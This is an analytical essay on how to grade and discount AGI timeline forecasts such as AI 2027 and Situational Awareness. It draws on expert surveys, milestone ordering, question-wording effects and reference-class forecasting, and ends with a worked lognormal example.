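In August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%, depending on which measures it used and how it combined them, and used 75% to calculate new dates. Uplift was still much further behind than most categories. The largest error was in public attention to AI, because the survey chosen to measure it showed no increase. Company finances had improved since February. Between February and August, Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote on Second Thoughts that revenue was ahead of the forecast and that valuations were close to the $1 trillion forecast for April 2026.

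The rise from 65% to 75% does not show that AI progress sped up by that much, because the team also changed what it counted. It dropped the mid-2025 test scores, including the poor SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 computing predictions. It also began grading uplift separately for public and internal AI systems. Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, but a fair comparison would grade the same list of predictions on both dates.

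An outside check was more favourable than the team's first grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) concluded that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. That would be four months of forecast progress in five months, or 80% of the forecast pace. But some of these verdicts must have been generous, since even at the end of the year the best SWE-bench score was below the 85% forecast for mid-2025.

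Some predictions have no meaningful pace. The team judged the scenario's early-2026 section on coding automation very accurate, but the mid-2026 section, in which China nationalises its AI research, largely inaccurate. Adjusting for a 75% pace would move that event to late 2026. The Chinese government could decide this at any time or never, though, and faster computers would not predictably bring the decision closer.

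### What the pace does to the later dates

To adjust a predicted date, a reader divides the number of months between publication and that date by the pace multiplier, then counts that many months from publication. With publication in April 2025 and a multiplier of 0.65, a January 2027 prediction moves from 21 months after publication to about 32, which is December 2027. A December 2027 prediction moves from 32 months to about 49, which is May 2029.

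| Stage | Scenario date | Months after publication | At 65% pace | At 75% pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | January 2027 | 21 | December 2027 | August 2027 |
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 23 | March 2028 | November 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 28 | November 2028 | May 2028 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 31 | April 2029 | September 2028 |
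| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 32 | May 2029 | November 2028 |

The February choice of average alone can move the projected date for superintelligence by up to 17 months. The lowest figure, 58%, puts the automated coder in April 2028 and superintelligence in November 2029. The highest, 84%, puts them in May 2027 and June 2028.

### Why later stages may not stretch by the same factor

Dividing every date by one number assumes that whatever slowed AI in 2025 will slow each later stage equally. At 65% of the forecast pace, the 11 months between the automated coder and superintelligence become 17. But the scenario's two parts were forecast differently. The forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The forecasts for the stages after the superhuman coder started with how long each step would take if only people worked on the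 software, then shortened that time to allow for AI doing the research. A step that would take people 50 months takes five if AI speeds up the work tenfold, but ten if the speed-up is only fivefold. Revenue and test scores in 2025 are weak evidence of how large the speed-up will be.

The authors acknowledged that the progress they had placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, so a year's progress could take anywhere from about two and a half months to five years.

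The trends can also change. The team expects growth in training compute and in the number of researchers to slow. Allowing for this moved its February estimates for full coding automation from late 2027 to mid-2028 and for superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030, which lengthened the period between them by about six months.

An error only at the start, by contrast, should delay every stage by the same number of months, as in the late-start case of the invented 1990 table. Kokotajlo thought the uplift score was low mainly because he had overestimated uplift in April 2025, and that uplift had since grown at about the expected rate. If so, and an automated coder arrived 11 months late, in December 2027, superintelligence would follow in November 2028 instead of May 2029.

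### How the authors revised their dates

The first revisions made the dates later. According to a May 2025 note on Lifland and Jurkovic's forecast, Lifland had changed the model in response to feedback, and by July the changes had made its median a year and a half later. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project introduced a new model that put full coding automation about three to five years later than the old one. A major reason was that the new model assumed AI would boost research less before it could automate all coding.

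The authors' personal forecasts moved less than the model's. Lifland had never fully trusted the original model, which gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder when his own median was 2030. News reports confused some of these figures, and AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says articles in the *Guardian* and elsewhere contained substantial errors.

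The forecast dates moved earlier again during 2026. Most of the new forecasts are for an automated coder, defined as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder.

| Forecast made | Stage | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2030s |
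| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The April dates come from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and the August ones from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The medians don't show how much the forecasters differed in certainty. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

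#### Three methods in August

The August update added two ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive, based on company revenue and coding uplift (how much AI speeds up software engineers' work). Previously the team had relied on task lengths, but nobody knew what length would correspond to full automation, or how sharply the trend would accelerate.

A simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2x, the doubling time was five months, and an automated coder would correspond to 20x. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

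The projected date depends heavily on the starting figure. A trial by METR, which measures task lengths, found uplift of only 1.04–1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in a survey, and Kokotajlo thought they probably overestimated it. With the same doubling time and target, starting from 4x gives September 2027, while starting from 1.04x gives April 2030.

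All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The 75% pace also gave a similar date, mid-2027, for the automated coder. But the same people chose the inputs for every method, and the team conceded that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, so the agreement is weaker evidence than similar results from separate teams would be.

#### The November reversal

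Less than three months later, the team changed its forecasts sharply because of new evidence from METR, which had investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's AI was improving about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which matches 2 to the power of 0.8. They estimated that this speed-up was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

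Even Kokotajlo's August version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. The whole team now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028. Simple extrapolations of several measures put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. When the team kept only the runs of its own model that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, the median date was February 2027.

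AI's contribution to its own research had been one of the weakest parts of the forecast in February, so this was a striking change. But it rests largely on one investigation of one company, and Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted part of the report. Applying the same conversion to both ends of METR's range gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation.

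Other forecasters reacted to the same report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists many sceptics as well as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If several people bring their dates forward after reading one report, their new dates are not independent evidence.

### Criticism of the model and the grades

Second Thoughts objected that the 65% pace mostly reflected things such as test scores and data centres, which don't directly measure what AI can do in the real world. It considered uplift, which had scored only 17%, the most important part of the forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that uplift was an educated guess and that its low score came mostly from revising the starting value. They also argued that revenue, which was ahead of the forecast, is closely related to AI's real usefulness.

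The reply is a good reason not to conclude that AI was improving at 17% of the expected speed. But the original mistake still matters, because if the forecasters misjudged how much AI was helping researchers in the month they published, their estimates for 2027 should have wide margins of error too. The critic accepted that revenue was extraordinarily high for such a young technology, but thought it was low given the test scores.

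Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecast task lengths with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the lengths implied by *AI 2027* were more than 110 times those in the two companies' real work. Part of this gap arises because the forecast figures measure test tasks, and real work is messier. If the ratio stayed constant, the real figures would still be growing at the forecast rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal figure grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* projected. This evidence covers only a few months at one company, but it is a reason to doubt forecasts that treat test tasks as a substitute for research.

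Naam's data and METR's finding can both be right. AI could speed up research considerably by doing many short tasks that people choose and check, even if it can't manage a long project alone. The forecast in *AI 2027* also depends on AI managing long projects alone, because a superhuman AI researcher has to do all the cognitive work.

### Scorecards for *Situational Awareness*

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. A scorecard two years later covered eight of his main predictions. It rated three as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left the other two ungraded because it was too early to tell.

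The correct predictions were mostly about inputs and near-term ability. Investment had grown even faster than Aschenbrenner expected, computing power and algorithms had improved at about the forecast rate, and AI matched college graduates on many knowledge tasks. The prediction that freely downloadable models would fade was marked wrong, because the best of them were only about three to six months behind the leading models. The prediction of AGI by 2027 could not yet be graded.

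Verdicts such as "on track" are easier to understand than a pace multiplier, but they can't be used to calculate a new date. They can also hide a shortfall. The scorecard's grader gave no credit for revenue, because Aschenbrenner had sketched about $100 billion a year and even a generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. The grader also stated in advance what would change each verdict, which makes it harder to reinterpret a prediction once the outcome is known. For instance, the prediction about downloadable models would return to "open" if those models fell more than about 18 months behind for two generations in a row.

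### What early rows can reveal about late ones

An early success is strong evidence for a later stage only if people who doubt that stage expected the early one to fail, and many did not. Second Thoughts argued that people who expect explosive progress and people who expect gradual progress make similar predictions until AI is close to AGI. Lifland replied that some evidence should separate the two views earlier, though it might be hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* similarly points out that someone can expect test scores to rise quickly and still expect AGI late, because they think the tests measure little of what AGI requires.

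For example, suppose a reader gives the explosive view a 30% chance. If an early success was 60% likely under that view and 50% likely under the gradual view, the success raises the explosive view's chance only to 34%. If it was 15% likely under the gradual view, the same success raises that chance to 63%. Growth in data centres is closer to the first case, since both sides expected it, while a measured acceleration of research caused by AI is closer to the second.

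Early misses can be more conclusive than early successes. AI can't be superintelligent under the scenario's definitions until it is superhuman at coding, so if the coding stage comes late enough, superintelligence can't arrive by its original date. Reaching the coding stage on time would only keep the later dates possible.

The rows that could be most useful for predicting 2027 are also the hardest to measure. In the scenario, uplift in AI software research reaches 1.9x by the end of 2026, but estimates of uplift vary widely with the method and the people surveyed. In February, the team expected that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be highly confident about whether the rapid AI-driven phase would begin in 2027.

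## Whether stages came in the forecast order and at the forecast intervals

AI researchers surveyed in 2016 put milestones in the right order somewhat more often than chance, mainly because they placed a few very hard tasks last. Forecast intervals are less reliable than forecast order. The regular gaps in several well-known tables came from assumptions or from the format of a questionnaire, not from measurements of how long earlier technologies took. If a table's stages are arriving late, moving every date later by the same amount may therefore not make it accurate, because its order and spacing stay the same.

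### Sequences that can't fail and sequences that can

Some stages can only come in one order because of how they are defined, as is true of much of *AI 2027*. Nobody can automate every job before automating truck driving, and a technology can't be in wide use in Japan before it works anywhere in the world. A grader should leave such pairs of stages out of any test of the forecast order.

Other sequences depend on a theory of how people will reach a later stage. A permanent lunar base might help a crew on its way to Mars, but a government could send the crew without one. Often no theory connects the stages. Winning at poker, for instance, doesn't help a robot fold laundry.

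### Counting pairs

A simple way to test the order is to check, for every pair of milestones, whether the one forecast earlier also arrived earlier. If only one of the two has arrived, it came first, so the grader can score the pair without waiting for the other. Pairs in which neither has arrived can't be scored yet, and pairs with the same forecast date have no forecast order to test. A random ordering would get about half of the scored pairs right.

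The table shows the results of this test for the eight milestones from the 2016 survey whose outcomes are fairly clear. None of them has to come before another by definition. Each row compares a milestone only with those that researchers expected later, so each pair appears once.

| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome | Pairs in forecast order | Reversed | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
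| Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by 2023 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Folding laundry | About 2022 | Not by 2024 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| High-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simple Python code | 2026 | 2021 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Publishable theorems | 2066 | 2026, on a generous reading | – | – | – |
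| Total | | | 14 | 8 | 5 |

The eight milestones form 28 pairs, one of which has no forecast order because both were forecast for 2026. Of the 22 settled pairs, 14 (64%) came in the forecast order. Seven of those 14 involve poker, which researchers correctly expected to come first. Without poker, seven of the 15 settled pairs came in the forecast order, which is no better than chance.

The disputed date for publishable theorems doesn't affect this count, because researchers expected that milestone last and it comes after all the other dated milestones whether or not AI has reached it. The missing dates for Angry Birds and laundry leave four pairs undecided, because the last clear reports that AI couldn't do these tasks are older than its success in the Putnam contest. If AI still couldn't do either task when it reached the two mathematics milestones, 14 of 26 pairs (54%) came in order. If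 it had already done both, 18 of 26 (69%) did.

Counting all 32 milestones gives a similar result. Using the median forecasts listed by Levermore and the arrival years that Alexander assigned in 2023, the order of 201 pairs of milestones can be checked, and 135 of them (67%) came in the forecast order. But 44 of those 135 pair one of the 11 milestones reached by then with one of four that researchers had expected at least 20 years after the survey. Without those four milestones, the share falls to 58%. AI has since reached the Putnam milestone, which adds a pair in the wrong order for every task that was forecast to come sooner but that AI still couldn't do at the time.

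Alexander's tables conflict on whether AI had reached two milestones, making new video from a scene and transcribing speech. If neither is counted as reached, 134 of 180 settled pairs (74%) came in the forecast order. The disputed verdicts change this figure by several percentage points, but either way the forecast order did better than chance without being reliable.

Levermore tested the order differently, by giving each milestone the forecast for another one chosen at random. This worsened the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.31. But he tried only one shuffle, and the average over all possible shuffles, using his verdicts, would be about 0.27. The researchers did have some idea of which tasks AI would manage first, but less than the single shuffle suggests.

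Respondents to the 2022 survey had almost no ability to predict which tasks AI would achieve first. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1–0.2 between the tasks they expected AI to achieve soonest and the ones it achieved. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ordering, and one of about 0 would mean the ordering was unrelated to events.

### Why reasoning came before laundry

The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry before it could write a good history essay, write a simple program or answer open-ended questions, but AI did all three before it could fold laundry. Moravec had described this pattern, now known as Moravec's paradox, in *Mind Children* in 1988. He observed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or checkers more easily than they could match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving.

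He explained this by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people use them without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels hard because humans are not especially good at it. How hard a task feels to people is therefore a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine.

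Another possible explanation is the supply of training data. People have written a huge amount of text that AI can learn from, but there is no comparable record of what hands feel and do while folding a shirt. Under either explanation, AI would write essays before it folded laundry, so the survey can't show which matters more. Neither fully explains Angry Birds, which requires no body, though a player must predict how objects will fly and fall.

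Moravec's robot timeline puts human-like reasoning last, in 2030–2040, which seems to be the reverse of what happened. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, when no available robot could do ordinary housework as well as people. If each generation is judged only by its new ability, reasoning came too early. But if the last generation must also have all the physical abilities of the earlier ones, it can't arrive before them, so the forecast order can't be wrong. A grader has to choose between these readings before scoring the forecast.

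### Stages that people bypassed

A stage can also drop out of the sequence because people find another way to get what they want. Respondents to Japan's 1992 survey expected an international network using ISDN, a system for carrying voice and data digitally over telephone lines, to cover almost every country in 2004. They expected people to be widely searching electronic libraries of text, images and film in 2005. Yokoo lists the library among the topics that had come true at least in part, but lists ISDN among the failures because a substitute, the internet, had made the worldwide network unnecessary.

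In a pair count, the library and ISDN are in reverse order, and that will not change. Someone who waited for the ISDN network as a sign that online services were close would still have been waiting as those services spread without it.

Japan's 1982 survey described the same stage in terms that still applied after the technology changed. It forecast, for 1994, an international data network that covered almost every country and connected to Japan's own. Yokoo counts the network as realised.

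The 1987 survey forecast widespread use of optical memory cards holding more than 10 gigabits, for purposes such as digital books, for 1997. People do now read digital books, but they use other technologies instead of the cards. When a table lists a specific technology as a step towards a later stage, a reader should ask whether that stage needs it.

### Whether anyone measured the intervals

A grader checks an interval by comparing the forecast time between two stages with the actual time. The examples below come from the 2016 AI survey and RAND's 1964 space forecasts.

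| Stages | Forecast gap | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Poker to history essay | 4 years | 4 years |
| History essay to Putnam contest | 28 years | 2 years |
| Putnam contest to publishable theorems | 15 years | About 1 year, on a generous reading |
| First Moon landing to permanent lunar base | About 15 years | At least 57 years |

A late start would not explain these errors, because it would delay every stage equally and leave the intervals between them unchanged. Mathematics milestones that researchers had expected to be spread over decades came close together. The gap between the first Moon landing and a lunar base grew to several times its forecast length.

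#### Moravec's decades

Moravec's table gives each robot generation exactly ten years. He could work from the measured growth of computing power, but that trend produces equal gaps only with a further assumption. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows about 32-fold in a decade, so ten-year gaps imply that matching each animal in his sequence takes roughly 32 times as much computing power as matching the one before.

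Moravec's comparison with animal brains was too loose to establish such regular steps. It also left out the time people would need to write or train the programs. He later postponed the lizard-like robots by as long as the gap between two generations.

#### From working technology to everyday use

Respondents to Japan's recent surveys forecast when a technology will first work and when it will be available or widely used in Japan. In the ninth survey, NISTEP reported a gap of nearly ten years between the two dates for some technologies, including medical treatment, hydrogen and nuclear energy, and usually a slightly shorter gap for others. Among 54 of the priority topics in energy, resources and the environment, the median gap is eight years, and 46 have gaps of seven to nine years.

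The forecast gap before everyday use is surprisingly uniform for such different technologies. It is exactly eight years for thin-film solar cells, desert crops and carbon storage under the ocean floor. This may be partly because the answer form used periods of five or ten years. An expert who ticked the next period for everyday use would imply a gap of 5, 7.5 or 10 years between the midpoints of the two periods.

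The tenth survey, in 2014, let respondents name any single year up to 2050, and the most common gap between the two median dates for a topic was five years. According to figures in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016), among the experts who answered both rounds, 30% of first-round answers had a gap of exactly five years, 28% had none and 12% had exactly ten. Only 5% had a gap of six to nine years, a span that includes the typical gaps in the previous survey.

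Five-year gaps became more common when experts reconsidered their answers in the second round. Nearly nine-tenths of the original five-year gaps stayed the same, and experts who changed an answer of zero or ten years most often moved to five. The surveys also covered different topics, so the answer form may not explain the whole change between them. But if experts had been relying on records of how long adoption takes, their answers would probably not have clustered so strongly at zero, five and ten years.

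Actual intervals vary much more than forecast ones. Among the AI products in Firschein's 1973 survey, dictation software took about 19 years to go from a limited version to one that met the full description. Factory robots still don't meet their full description more than 40 years after a limited version appeared. The Japanese surveys asked about a slightly different interval, but these examples are enough reason to doubt that one standard gap suits most technologies.

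#### Round years

The dates themselves also cluster on round numbers. In the first round of Japan's tenth survey, the median date for technical success was exactly 2025 for 362 of 931 topics and exactly 2020 for another 245. Those two years account for 65% of the topics, and the four years between them for only 27%. A list sorted by date would therefore show progress in five-year jumps.

The medians in the 2016 AI survey also cluster at round numbers. For 15 of the 32 milestones, the median answer was exactly ten years, so the medians don't show which of those 15 would come first. Another eight had medians at other multiples of five years. When one stage is dated five years ahead and another ten, the gap may reflect little more than a feeling that the second is harder.

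### Bunching and postponement in Japan

Japanese forecasts became more concentrated in the middle of the period the surveys covered. The Institute for Future Engineering classed 72% of topics in the 1971 survey as medium-term forecasts and 95.6% in the 1992 survey. Long-term forecasts didn't exceed 4% in any of the first five surveys. The institute doesn't give exact limits for "medium-term", and only contrasts topics expected within ten years with those expected after nearly thirty.

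NISTEP reported that about 80% of the topics in the 1992 survey, some 920, were forecast for 2001 to 2010, although the survey looked almost thirty years ahead. With so many dates close together, a small change in respondents' answers could reverse the order of two topics forecast for 2004 and 2006.

Some of the bunching probably comes from the choice of topics. Organisers had little reason to ask about imminent events, and they may have avoided those that seemed too remote. Medians can also add to the bunching, because if some experts expect an event in five years and others in thirty, the median can fall between those dates even if few experts chose a date in that range.

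Repeating the questions can bring the dates even closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba found that experts who had given early dates tended to move them later in the second round, while those who had given late dates tended to move them earlier. The median moved for about a fifth of the topics, usually to a date two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed for half the topics.

New events can lead experts to lengthen the intervals between forecast dates while keeping their order. In NISTEP's *Perspectives of Science and Technology in the post COVID-19 era*, a follow-up to the eleventh survey, experts tended to move early topics earlier and late topics later. A reader who shifted every date by the same number of years would have missed this change.

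#### The cancer topic that kept its distance

Preventing the spread of cancer appeared in successive surveys, each time with a later forecast date. Yokoo gives two dates for some surveys because the organisers asked specialists in both medicine and life science about the topic.

| Survey | Forecast date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 years |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 years |
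| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 years |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 years |
| 2010 | 2023 | 13 years |

The forecast date moved 30 years later over 33 years of surveys. The goal seemed to be about 15 years away throughout, although the wording varied between developing a treatment and putting it into use. The two groups of specialists disagreed by three or four years on what was supposed to be the same topic, which suggests that forecast intervals of a few years mean little.

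The forecast date for advanced traffic control slipped in much the same way, from 1983 in the first survey to 2003 in the fifth. Organisers have more reason to repeat a topic that hasn't been achieved, which makes failures easier to follow across surveys, so these examples don't show that all forecasts slip at this rate. Readers can check a table against its earlier editions. If a stage was the same number of years away in several of them, its latest date deserves little trust as an estimate of the remaining work.

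### Is AI always about twenty years away?

Alexander describes a similar joke about AI, called Platt's law after Charles Platt, who noticed that forecasts of transformative AI were always about 30 years away. Alexander suggests that people without a detailed view may choose a number of years that sounds reasonable. Thirty years is close enough to be interesting, but usually too far off for anyone to hold the forecaster to it.

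In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) examined 257 published predictions going back to the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI, and they assigned each a single median date. The most common predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled earlier ones that had failed.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' rests on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public dataset had no column identifying experts. They had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority rather than a model or an argument. Rodney Brooks, Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had explained their reasoning for some predictions but not others. Sotala (2016), in *Error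 in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

Armstrong then compared groups defined by people's actual fields. Grace published the results:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
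| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict a wait of 10 to 25 years, and much less likely to predict a very long one. This doesn't show that working on AGI makes people optimistic, because people who think AGI is near may be more likely to work on it. Armstrong still saw a preference for 10 to 25 years in every group except the one labelled "others", but he warned that the data were very sparse. The collection does show a cluster in this range, but the cluster's size depends on whose predictions the collectors included.

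Some predictions in the cluster could still be right. Someone who said in 2010 that AI was 15 to 25 years away was naming a date between 2025 and 2035, and most of that period is still to come. But people gave similar answers in very different decades. If forecasters choose 20 years whatever the state of the technology, the number is weak evidence of how much work remains.

#### Predictions within a lifetime

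Armstrong and Sotala also tested the claim that people predict AI just in time to see it themselves. The technology writer Kevin Kelly called this the Maes–Garreau law. If the law held strongly, a 30-year-old might expect AI in about 50 years and a 60-year-old in about 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared each predicted date with the year the forecaster would turn 80 and found no support for the claim.

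AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reaches a similar conclusion by correlating forecasters' ages with how far away they placed AI. The law implies that older people should give clearly shorter times, making the correlation strongly negative, but it was almost zero (−0.017). Although some other influence could be hiding the effect, these data give no reason to discount a forecast just because its author would live to see it come true.

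### How the question changes the date

Forecast dates also depend on whether a survey asks for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening or for its probability by a given year. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each version to half of their respondents, asking when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The group asked for years put a 50% chance at 17 years away (about 2040), while the answers of the group asked for probabilities put it at 34 years (about 2057). The published date of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight, so it partly reflects that choice of weighting.

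To combine the answers, the team fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities, which gives an estimated chance of arrival by any date. It then averages the curves and finds the year when the average reaches 50%. This is a sensible way to summarise the answers, but it can't show which version of the question draws answers closer to what people believe.

The difference varies by milestone, so a reader can't correct for wording by adding a fixed number of years. In the 2016 survey, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of composing a Top 40 song said within ten years, while those asked how likely this was within ten years said 27.5%. Levermore compared ten such forecasts and found that asking for probabilities gave later dates for five, the same dates for three and earlier dates for two.

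The fixed periods were usually 10, 20 and 50 years, which may have suggested to respondents that AI could take a long time. Asking for a year may have encouraged them to pick a round number such as ten. Wording can change the intervals between stages as well as their dates, because a version that doubles the lead time of every stage also doubles the gaps between them.

#### All tasks and all jobs

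The discrepancy is larger when the same event is described in two ways. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply, and also when machines could do the same for every occupation.

| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

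An occupation consists largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able, or nearly able, to do every occupation. Yet the forecasts put the two events generations apart. A reader can find this kind of inconsistency before any date has passed by checking whether one stage in a table implies another.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a particularly difficult job may have led them to give later dates.

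The team also asked researchers indirectly, by having them estimate how much of the way to human-level performance their own field had come since they started working in it. At a steady rate of progress, human-level performance would be a median of 19 years away, compared with 24 years for all tasks and 93 for all occupations when the team asked directly. The indirect method still depends on researchers' judgement of past progress, and it covers only one field at a time.

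Before relying on the gap between two dates in a table, a reader should check that both come from the same kind of question. If an early date comes from a question about tasks and the last date from one about occupations, the difference in wording alone could account for decades of the gap.

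## How to discount an AGI timeline table

Discounting a timeline table means giving each date a wider range and sometimes moving the centre of that range. Multiplying the time until each date by 1.3 without widening the ranges corrects an average error but leaves the forecast looking more precise than it is. The centre can move earlier as well as later, because some forecasters have been too cautious.

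A reader can discount an AGI timeline table by moving the forecaster's best guess towards the average result of similar past cases, and widening the forecaster's range towards the range of those results. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, applied it to the costs of roads and railways under the name "reference class forecasting".

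Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of working on a team that was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team guessed it would need 18 to 30 months. One member, a curriculum expert, then tried to recall how similar teams had done from the same stage. About 40% had given up, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later. The earlier teams that finished had elapsed-time ratios of 3.5 to 5, measured against a guess of two years. Moving the date to eight years would have corrected the guess but left out the 40% chance that the team never finished.

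For an AGI table, the procedure has six steps:

1. Restate each row so that a stranger could tell whether it has happened.
2. Choose one or more reference classes of past forecasts.
3. Use them to set a central elapsed-time ratio and a spread.
4. Set aside a chance that the row never happens as described.
5. Decide how closely the errors in different rows are linked.
6. Revise the ratio as rows fall due.

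### Restating the rows

Readers need to decide what would count as AGI before they can discount a prediction of "AGI, 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the State of AI Report made this prediction in October 2026 without defining AGI. Lee contrasts it with a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. The panel's median forecast was 2050. The 23-year gap may reflect both different views of AI progress and different ideas of AGI, and no ratio can separate the two.

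A row with several conditions also needs a rule for partial success. When the State of AI Report graded its ten predictions for the previous year, it counted a prediction as a hit only if every condition was met. It recorded two hits, five partial successes and three misses.

The reader should also write down what each date assumes. The AI Futures Project's dates, for example, leave out the possibility that the industry will slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to do so.

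### Setting the ratio and the spread

The median elapsed-time ratio in the reference class gives the centre, and the range of the middle 80% gives the spread. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, recommends starting with at least 20 to 30 past cases. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says the class should include failed projects, because people tend to remember successful ones.

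Disagreement among forecasters is a rough check on whether the spread is wide enough. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2025) helped write the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*, but expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters did.

A single assumption can matter even more. The AI Futures Project's later model has 33 parameters. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing one of them could move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049, which is about ten times as far from the note's publication in early 2026. That parameter controls whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and nobody can yet tell from the data whether it does.

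### A worked example

The figures in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose a table has three rows, due 2, 4 and 6 years after publication, and the reader settles on a median ratio of 1.3 with an 80% range of about 0.5 to 3.4.

These figures describe a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve. It suits waiting times because a ratio can't be negative and because it treats double the median and half the median as equally large errors. The standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.75. The ends of the 80% range lie 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, so they equal the median multiplied and divided by e^(1.28 × 0.75), or about 2.6.

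| Row due after | Discounted median | 80% range | Chance of arriving by the forecast date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.6 years | 1.0–6.8 years | 36% |
| 4 years | 5.2 years | 2.0–13.6 years | 36% |
| 6 years | 7.8 years | 3.0–20.4 years | 36% |

A row is on time if its ratio is 1 or less. The natural logarithm of 1 is 0 and that of 1.3 is 0.262, so a ratio of 1 lies 0.262/0.75, or 0.35, standard deviations below the centre. A bell curve has 36% of its area below that point. Every row therefore has the same 36% chance of being on time, because the same ratio applies to all of them.

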